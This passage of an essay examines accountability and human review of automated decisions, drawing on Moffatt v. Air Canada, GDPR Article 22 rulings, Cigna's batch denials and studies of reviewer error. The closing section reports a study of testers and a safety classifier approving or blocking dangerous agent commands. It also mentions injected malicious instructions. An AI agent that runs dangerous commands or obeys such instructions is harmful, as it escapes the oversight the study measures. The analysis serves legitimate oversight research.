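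In List's account, an entity is fit to be held responsible if it can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has the information it needs for those judgements, and controls its choices. Many companies qualify, because they have compliance departments and ethics committees, and an outsider can challenge what they do and get a reasoned reply. List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not qualify too, though in 2021 he thought that existing systems did not. Language models have since strengthened the case that one could, at least on the first condition, because they can discuss at length whether a refusal is fair.

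*Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) argues that companies and AI agents differ too much for one to serve as a model for the other. List himself discusses a difference that seems important here, that a company may respond to reasons only because its members do. When a tribunal writes to a company, a person opens the letter and can persuade colleagues to change a policy. List answers that it doesn't matter how an entity responds to reasons as long as it does. He may be right, but then someone has to show that each system can. The information condition is enough to rule out a filter that turns a letter into a score and compares it with 5%, because the filter never receives the payslip.

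A filter also has no money, though the law could in theory change that. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission explore a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter to the Commission the following year.

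Suppose the agency's filter becomes an electronic person with a fund of £50,000, and a faulty update causes £200,000 of harm to claimants. If only the filter is liable, the claimants lose £150,000 and the agency that installed the update loses nothing beyond the fund. If the agency must cover the rest, the filter's legal status adds little beyond administrative work. In either case, somebody would still have to represent the filter in court.

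List recognizes this and wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility, so that nobody can escape by saying that "the algorithm did it". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, and that liability can be transferred only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. If that objection is right, the company analogy still depends on actual companies to bear the responsibility.

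### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, a party must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it did nothing wrong. The food industry works under such rules, as List notes, and the law could treat filters the same way. This may help the warehouse worker who has missed a month's rent more than a theory of accountability would, because the worker would not have to prove that anyone was careless, and no court would have to decide whether a filter can reason.

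Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms that many hands produce. It moves the cost of bad luck from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm, who then have a motive to be extremely careful. This is compatible with the three premises. Strict liability is one way for the law to put premise 3 into practice, because the party that pays is the owner or operator, who has money and can change the system.

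But it doesn't replace accountability. An agency could send the claimant £380 with a printed apology and never find out about the holiday pay. Whether the agency then fixed the problem would depend on the size of the bill. HMRC's compensation for its Child Benefit enquiries was far too small to make an organisation change its methods. Questions from a parliamentary committee can matter more than a sum that small.

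### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Air Canada tested premise 3 in a dispute with a customer, Jake Moffatt, over a few hundred dollars. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests made after the trip.

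An employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, in Canadian dollars. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and later one back for $845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline then exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

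Moffatt took the claim, without a lawyer, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case and gave his reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean, "in effect", that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

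The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada relied on its contract terms as well, but it did not supply them, so he rejected that defence too.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02.

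Bovens's definition fits the case closely, with Air Canada as the actor and the tribunal as the forum. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the airline made no effort to explain how the chatbot worked or why it gave bad information, so the tribunal easily found negligence. An actor that won't explain itself can still face consequences if it is the kind of actor that can pay damages.

Proving that its chatbot was as capable as an employee would not have helped Air Canada. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its representatives told customers, including human ones, but employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

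Rivers seems to have made two arithmetic mistakes of his own. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, but his calculation uses $1,630.36. He also gave the reduced price of the flight to Toronto as $474.23, when it adds up to $464.23. Together the errors make the damages $20 too low. A filter that checks sums would have caught both, but anyone can find them because Rivers had to publish his reasons and sign them.

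The decision has limited weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. It also rests on negligence, so a company that showed it had tested its chatbot carefully might escape liability under the same rule, though it would still have to explain itself to the tribunal.

### The weakest premise

Premise 3 was easy to apply to Air Canada, because one company ran the website and nobody disputed whose chatbot it was. It is harder to apply to the benefits agency, where more people are involved. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". If "those who chose, tuned and relied on" the filter are forty people in three organisations, each can blame the others.

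The premise can still hold if each party answers for its own choices. The provider can answer for how it tested the filter and which error rates it disclosed. The agency can answer for the threshold and for using a filter that is never given the payslip. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe setting such a threshold as an accountability decision as well as a technical one, and recommend recording the justification. None of this ensures that a forum will call anyone to account, so organisations often name a manager in advance.

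List argues that unpredictability alone does not absolve the makers and operators of a learning machine. He quotes Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that they cannot be responsible for what the machine does because nobody can predict it. The agency's filter supports List's view. The agency can't predict which wrong refusals the filter will miss, but it installed the filter knowing that it would miss about one in ten. Harder cases, in which everyone took proper care and harm still followed, may leave a gap in responsibility.

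Premise 2, that a filter cannot answer, bear consequences or change for reasons, is the weakest of the three because it describes present systems and law, which can change. Language models have already weakened part of it. Even if it failed completely, though, the agency would gain very little. A caseworker can answer to a forum, lose her job and learn from criticism, but the agency still has to answer for her decisions. A filter with the same abilities would at most join the list of accountable parties. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3, and the IBM line's emphasis on what computers can't do is misplaced.

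### A filter that never errs

If the agency's filter stopped every wrong refusal and let every sound one through, it might seem that nobody would have anything left to answer for.

However, a refusal is wrong only under some rule. Suppose the rules count holiday pay as earnings in the month an employer pays it. The refusal of the warehouse worker's claim is then correct, and the perfect filter passes it. She may accept that the filter applied the rule correctly but still want to know why a woman with no job has to wait a month for help. That question is for whoever made the rule. Bovens's definition covers it because the obligation is to justify conduct, and conduct can need justifying even when it contains no errors.

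Somebody would also have to vouch for the filter. The evidence that it never errs would come from tests, and a forum could ask who ran them, which claims they covered, and who decided the right answers.

Still, most claimants would probably prefer a perfect filter to an agency that makes mistakes and explains them well. A perfect filter would remove much of the practical need for accountability. But no agency can buy one, and an agency that believed it had would be less likely to look for errors.

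### A clerk who copies the verdict

If the agency worries that its filter can't be accountable, it might hire a clerk to sign off on each decision. She sees the filter's verdict, "send" or "hold", on her screen, types the same word into a second box and signs her name. The filter still determines every decision, although a person now signs each one.

The clerk meets every condition in premise 1. She can appear before a tribunal, she can lose her job, and she would change her conduct if given a good reason. But when the tribunal asks why the warehouse worker's refusal went out, she can only say that the filter passed it. Dismissing her would achieve nothing, because the next clerk would copy the same verdicts. If the agency removed the post, the same letters would go out on the same days.

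A person who only copies verdicts is accountable for copying them accurately. She might be accountable for more if she could have opened the case file and didn't bother, and in that case so might the manager who gave her 500 verdicts a day to copy. But the fact that she could be held accountable for a decision does not make her accountable for one she did not make.

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, makes a similar complaint about real reviewers, such as the people who check posts for social networks. Their employers expect them to take responsibility for decisions they have no power over. Clyde argues that accountability belongs with the executives and technologists who run the system and design the review.

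The clerk may even make matters worse, because she gives the agency somebody to blame. Air Canada had no such person. If an employee had copied the chatbot's answer into an email and signed it, the airline could have apologised for her mistake and retrained her, while the chatbot went on giving the same answer.

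## When an approval counts as a human decision

The clerk who copies the filter's verdicts signs every letter, so formally a person made every decision. The agency would like a court to accept this view, because some legal duties apply only when a machine decides alone.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

The best-known of these duties come from Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers consequential decisions "based solely on automated processing". The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

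The court read Article 22 as prohibiting such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone objects, although the article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to them. An organisation that decides by machine alone therefore needs one of the three exceptions, which cover contracts, legal authorisation and consent.

The benefits agency has no contract with its claimants, and a claimant who must consent or go without money is hardly consenting freely. So the agency would need to rely on a law, which must include safeguards. Whichever exception applies, the claimant must at least be able to get a human to intervene, to give her own view and to contest the decision. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

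Article 22 doesn't define how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that an organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, the clerk's signature doesn't count as human involvement, but the guidelines don't bind courts.

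### A credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes they will behave alike. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect.

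SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, lost in 2020 and appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

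If SCHUFA was right, it didn't have to explain the score to OQ because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it had never seen how SCHUFA calculated it. The CJEU avoided this gap by ruling that calculating the score was itself a decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and the calculation was clearly automated. The score's effect on applicants was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

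The court found a decision at the scoring stage, where no bank employee was involved, so a bank can't solve SCHUFA's problem by having someone sign the refusals. It would have to change how it lends so that a low score no longer determined the outcome. The court did not say what an employee must do to turn a refusal into a human decision.

The immediate effect was to prohibit such scoring unless an exception applies. A German statute might have provided one, but it regulated the use of scores, not their calculation, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was enough.

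The ruling's implications for the benefits agency are less clear, and a court could reasonably decide either way. If the agency's caseworkers follow the model as closely as the banks followed SCHUFA, the model's recommendation plays the same "determining role". But the CJEU was partly worried about three parties shifting responsibility to one another, whereas the agency runs its own model and can be asked about it directly.

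A high rate of agreement also doesn't establish whether caseworkers reviewed the files. If 100 of the agency's 10,000 recommendations are wrong, caseworkers who check every file perfectly will agree with the model 99% of the time, while those who check nothing will agree 100% of the time. To tell them apart, a court would have to know what the caseworkers decided in the 100 cases where the model was wrong.

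The EDPS recommends in its briefing that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated by itself and design the oversight accordingly. The briefing doesn't present this as an interpretation of the law. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool. The briefing borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements like this.

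### Uber's reviewers

Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company said that members of a specialised risk team had examined the cases and made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to consider the reviewers themselves.

The appeal court treated Uber's deactivations of drivers as solely automated. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees involved had, and the court concluded that their role was little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain the deactivations, because the company's wish to protect its trade secrets did not outweigh the drivers' interest in knowing why they had lost their work.

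The ruling is useful to other claimants because Uber lost because it lacked evidence. The drivers did not have to prove that a reviewer in another country had barely looked at their files, which would have been nearly impossible. Drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to get such evidence. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports a European Trade Union Institute study's conclusion that changes now before EU lawmakers would weaken workers' data protection rights.

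The reviewers' powers matter as well as their qualifications. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human roles using computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. It treats the software as a machine that sometimes consults an "oracle", an outside source of answers, and the person as that oracle. A consultation is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. Stopping the machine doesn't count as an output.

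In an arrangement called trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries to the person, who can only let it continue or stop it. In endpoint action, it makes one real query at the end, and the person's answer is the result. In involved interaction, it makes several queries, with no limit set beforehand. A route planner, for instance, might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer a choice of several routes, or work out the journey with the driver from the start.

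A caseworker whose only buttons are "approve" and "hold" is a trivial monitor. One who can grant the claim, refuse it or pay part of it performs an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues criticize both Article 22 and the AI Act for oversimplifying these differences. They also expect trivial monitors to be especially prone to fatigue, automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence) and a lack of courage to stop the process.

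The classification measures what the person's answer can change, but not how much thought goes into it. A caseworker who has every option may still copy the recommendation each time, while one who can only press "hold" may keep a warehouse worker from losing a benefit. A court would need to examine both the options the caseworker had and how much thought she gave the case.

### What the affected person can find out

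Once a decision counts as automated, the person affected can ask how it was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU considered how good the answer must be. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The firm that ran the check would not properly explain the rating.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to the customer's data. It might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. It would not be enough to hand over a complex formula, which most people couldn't understand, or a detailed description of every step. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

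An explanation of that kind could be very useful to the warehouse worker. If the agency told her that a last payslip dated March would have led to approval, she would see that the model had misread her holiday pay. But she has a right to that explanation only if the refusal was automated. If the caseworker's approval makes it a human decision, she may have to rely on whatever reasons ordinary administrative law requires.

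### Newer tests in Britain, California and Colorado

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

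The new British provisions, which came into force in February 2026, also removed the general prohibition. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by machine alone if they tell people about it and let them respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

California's privacy regulator is more specific about the reviewer. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. A business avoids them only if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to start giving people notice, information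 about how it works and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, applied whenever an AI system made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. A system counted as a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and its output could alter the result. Even careful human review did not exempt a system. People who received an unfavourable decision could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, and its terms have remained in dispute.

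| Rule | Can a reviewer take a decision outside it? | What the reviewer must do | What applies otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Undefined; guidelines require authority, competence and a look at all relevant data | A prohibition with three exceptions |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes | Be meaningfully involved, taking account of how far profiling produced the decision | Permission with safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data |
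| California's rules | Yes | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Notice, information and usually an opt-out |
| Colorado's law, 2024 text | No | Nothing, for this purpose | Duties whenever AI is a substantial factor |

Two of the agency's caseworkers show how the tests differ. (California's rules cover only businesses, so suppose the agency is one.) The first caseworker sees only a name, a recommendation and two buttons. She fails California's test because she can't analyse the payslip, which is clearly relevant. The second can open the payslip but doesn't, and she fails too because the reviewer must actually do the analysis. Under the British wording, the first case looks almost as clear a failure, but the second is more open to dispute, since a caseworker with full access and full authority is involved in some sense.

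Suppose a third caseworker opens the payslip, thinks about it for nine minutes and wrongly concludes that the woman still has a job. Every test that has a category for human decisions would count this as one, because no test for human involvement depends on whether the decision was right.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU has not amended Article 22, but a proposal to do so has been under discussion since November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The European Commission proposed that the article state when automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would shift the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, seem to have had similar doubts. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed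 the apparent removal of the Commission's new structure from the Council's text.

A smaller change, to the exception for contracts, survived at least until May. If a human could have made a lending decision, a borrower can argue that automating it was not "necessary" for the loan contract. Under the explanatory text in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from that month, the fact that a human could also decide would not prevent the organisation from deciding by machine. This would help lenders and insurers considerably, but not the benefits agency, which has no contracts with claimants.

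EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own. In late November, Duball (2026) reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that the final negotiations had not begun. The commissioner responsible hoped Parliament would agree its position in the first quarter of 2027, but an adviser to one of its members expected the work to take longer than planned.

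### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign competent people to this oversight.

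Like the other high-risk duties, these start on 2 December 2027 for benefit decisions and the Act's other listed uses. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 only requires a human to have been present in the decision chain, while Article 14 requires one who can oversee it effectively. A caseworker who must click "approve" 500 times a day could satisfy Article 22 but fall far short of what Article 14 requires.

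Baum and Laux are right about the wording, but the Amsterdam court also examined what Uber's reviewers had been qualified to do. Article 14 also has a gap. It mainly regulates design, so a provider can comply fully by selling the agency a system with clear explanations and a working override button, even if the caseworker never presses it. The warehouse worker can use Article 22 to challenge what happened in her own case, while Article 14 deals with whether somebody could have intervened.

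Baum and Laux warn that someone who has to act before a process can continue is part of that process and may lack the distance to oversee it. This problem might arise if an agency tries to save money by having the same caseworker approve decisions and oversee the system. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent look for patterns across many decisions, and showing the caseworker where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

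Talia Gillis of Columbia Law School pointed out in *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (ECGI, 2022) that laws often require a human to decide but require testing only of the algorithm. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for instance, required a human to make the final decision when the impact was high, but its bias tests covered only the software's output. Such tests would miss an effect that Gillis and two co-authors showed with a formal model, in which removing protected characteristics from an algorithm can increase the final disparities between groups if the human who uses it is biased. The human might, for example, fill the gap with a prejudiced guess.

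### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags the bill if the pair isn't on Cigna's list of accepted combinations. A company doctor then signs the denial.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal Cigna documents that doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said they clicked and submitted 50 cases at a time without opening the patients' files. One patient, himself a doctor, was billed about $350 for a vitamin D test. He appealed, and an outside reviewer eventually found that the test had been medically necessary.

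At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending one minute on each would have taken the doctors 5,000 hours. They may have opened some files, but the average leaves time for very few.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and sped up payments to doctors for common and fairly cheap procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, because reviews took place after treatment, and that patients could appeal.

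If an insurance plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, reading 50 patient files would change nothing. The real human decision was to put that pair on the list, and a doctor who spent a week on the list could reasonably spend very little time on each bill. But this works only where the diagnosis alone determines coverage. Medical necessity often depends on the patient's history, and the outside reviewer's finding about the vitamin D test suggests that someone should have read the file in some of these cases. Patients who have already had the test have lost no care, but they may still have to pay for it.

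In July 2023, patients filed a class action in federal court in California, arguing, among other things, that their plans had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. A ruling at that stage assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so it did not settle how the doctors had worked.

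If the reports are accurate, PxDx would probably count as solely automated under Article 22, because the doctors did not consider the relevant data, even though they had the authority to change the outcome. Their review would also fail the second of California's three requirements, though exemptions for medical data would keep much of this work outside those rules. Cigna's point that PxDx isn't AI would not change either result, but it could matter a great deal in Colorado, where the 2024 law covered only AI systems.

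California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that health insurers use to review whether care is medically necessary, including reviews done after treatment. The tool may not deny, delay or change care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

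A doctor can't consider a clinical history in 1.2 seconds, so the kind of batch signing reported would break this rule wherever medical necessity was in question. The law is stronger than a requirement for "human review" because it lists what the human has to consider. An insurer could still refuse a bill automatically for other reasons, such as expired cover.

### Why organisations add a signature

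The agency's caseworkers spend 1,500 hours a month on their 10,000 claims. At Cigna's reported pace, they would finish in three hours and twenty minutes, and every claim would still have a signature. If a signature were enough to make a decision human, the agency could avoid the duties on automated decisions with half a day's work a month.

The claimant could then be worse off than if the agency had openly used no reviewer. A lawful automated refusal under Article 22 comes with a right to human intervention and information about the logic, but she gets neither under that article if the same model's refusal passes as a human decision. The warehouse worker could still use the ordinary appeal, but a borrower whose bank refuses a loan may have no equivalent.

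Courts can weaken the incentive by making organisations prove that the review was real, as the Amsterdam court did. A reviewer then helps the organisation only if it has records of what the reviewer knew and did. But somebody has to bring a case first, and people who receive a letter with a caseworker's name on it may never suspect that software was involved.

Legislators can also relax the stricter regime. British organisations now have less reason to disguise an automated decision, because they can usually make one openly if they provide the safeguards. The Council's draft would do something similar for contracts in the EU. Such changes should reduce the number of sham reviewers, but probably also the number of real ones.

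The law can also apply whether or not a human reviews the decision, as in Colorado's original text and in the AI Act, under which human involvement doesn't change a system's risk class. An organisation then gains nothing by adding a nominal reviewer. The drawback is that a lender that pays for careful review has the same duties as one that doesn't, so it may see little reason to keep paying. California's rules do reward careful review, but they may also reward a lender whose review only appears careful.

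On balance, it seems better to decide whether the duties apply by how serious the decision is, and to make proper review one of those duties. An organisation then has no reason to argue about whether its caseworkers were involved enough, and a regulator can focus on whether they did their work well. Small organisations with competent staff and simple software would, however, have to do some unnecessary paperwork.

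The regulator would still need a way to check. It could require a minimum review time, which is easy to log, but a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes while answering email. Records of which documents a reviewer opened are slightly better evidence, though a reviewer can open a payslip without reading the date.

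## How often human reviewers catch errors

A more direct check is to give reviewers some decisions already known to be wrong, mixed in with their usual work, and count how many they stop. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tried this with doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), and they missed omissions about as often as plain mistakes. If the benefits agency's caseworkers caught errors at the same rate, they would stop about 30 of the 100 wrong decisions in a month and approve the other 70.

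Other studies have found much lower catch rates, and some have found much higher ones. The rates are hard to compare partly because they depend on both how well a reviewer can tell good decisions from bad ones and how willing she is to object.

### Ability and readiness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, measures the two separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI. It needs two figures for each reviewer, her false alarm rate and her hit rate, which is the share of wrong decisions she stops. A function called z converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Then

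ability: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

reluctance: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A reviewer with a higher d′ is better at telling wrong decisions from sound ones. A reviewer with a higher c needs more evidence before she objects, much like a filter with a higher threshold.

| Caseworker | Wrong refusals she stops | Sound refusals she stops | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
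| Willing to object | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Reluctant to object | 50% | 5% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The reluctant caseworker and the one who tosses a coin catch the same share of errors, but they need different help. The reluctant one can recognise a wrong refusal almost as well as her willing colleague, and might catch more if her manager stopped discouraging overrides. Encouraging the coin-tosser to object more often would only stop more correct refusals along with the wrong ones.

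A caseworker whose screen shows only a recommendation and two buttons can do no better than chance at catching errors, however conscientious she is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that reviewers must detect relevant cues in order to monitor a system, and that a poor interface or too little time can keep them from doing so. Langer and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't detect an unfair output until somebody has chosen a standard of fairness to judge it by.

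### Automation bias, fatigue and rarity

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes experiments on both kinds of error.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The drop can't be explained by errors being rare or by a long shift, since errors were frequent and there were only 50 images to read. The size of the effect may differ in a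 real clinic, where AI errs less often and a patient is waiting for the result.

In the other experiment, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

People may defer to human experts as much as to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar degree whether it was labelled as an AI's or a human expert's. But an agency's model gives advice on every claim, which no human expert could do.

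The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people relied increasingly on systems that gave them direct answers, and then had trouble spotting even obvious errors.

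Fatigue is a separate problem, because a tired reviewer can miss an error even when she sees no recommendation. Psychologists have long studied it as "vigilance". *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people in those experiments watch for signals that appear briefly, so a moment's inattention can make them miss one. A mammogram or a benefit claim, however, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. A tired caseworker can therefore still read the payslip after her attention lapses, but she may click "approve" before she does.

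Even a rested reviewer who works alone can miss errors because they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. The agency's error rate is also 1%, so a caseworker who reviews 50 claims a day sees a wrong decision about once every two days.

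Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to report them, while their ability to recognise them hardly changes. People usually miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, and they may also stop searching sooner. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

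This reluctance to object is partly reasonable. A caseworker who wants to be right as often as possible should demand more evidence of an error when errors are rare. But a missed error does the agency far more harm than a false alarm, so the agency would want the caseworker to object on less evidence than that.

The three causes often occur together, but an agency could tell them apart with simple trials. It could hide the model's recommendation from some caseworkers to test for automation bias, compare catch rates before and after a break to test for fatigue, and plant more errors among the claims to test whether caseworkers miss errors because they are rare.

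### One dangerous command

Anthropic published a much larger study in August 2026 that probably combines all three. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code, its programming agent, in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran.

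Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode's classifier, which can approve actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

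If a company had required approval from both the person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The person would have added little because people caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

The testers caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked, perhaps because the missed commands were harder to recognise as dangerous. But the testers' low catch rate matters more than their tendency to miss the same commands as the classifier. If they had caught the classifier's misses at their overall rate of 13.6%, the testers and classifier together would still have caught only 90.5% of dangerous commands. Reviewers who caught half of those misses would have raised the total to 94.5%.

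The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but by then they had also seen at least 50 requests pass without trouble, which would make danger seem rare and the agent trustworthy. The later group may also have included more testers who approved requests without reading them, since they would reach the 50th request sooner.

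Anthropic's article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their d′ can't be calculated. Since the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals, many testers probably didn't read the request or didn't feel it was their place to object. More technical knowledge would not have helped them much.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer whose own customer database was at risk might well read more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

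Anthropic was also studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want a good result, since auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

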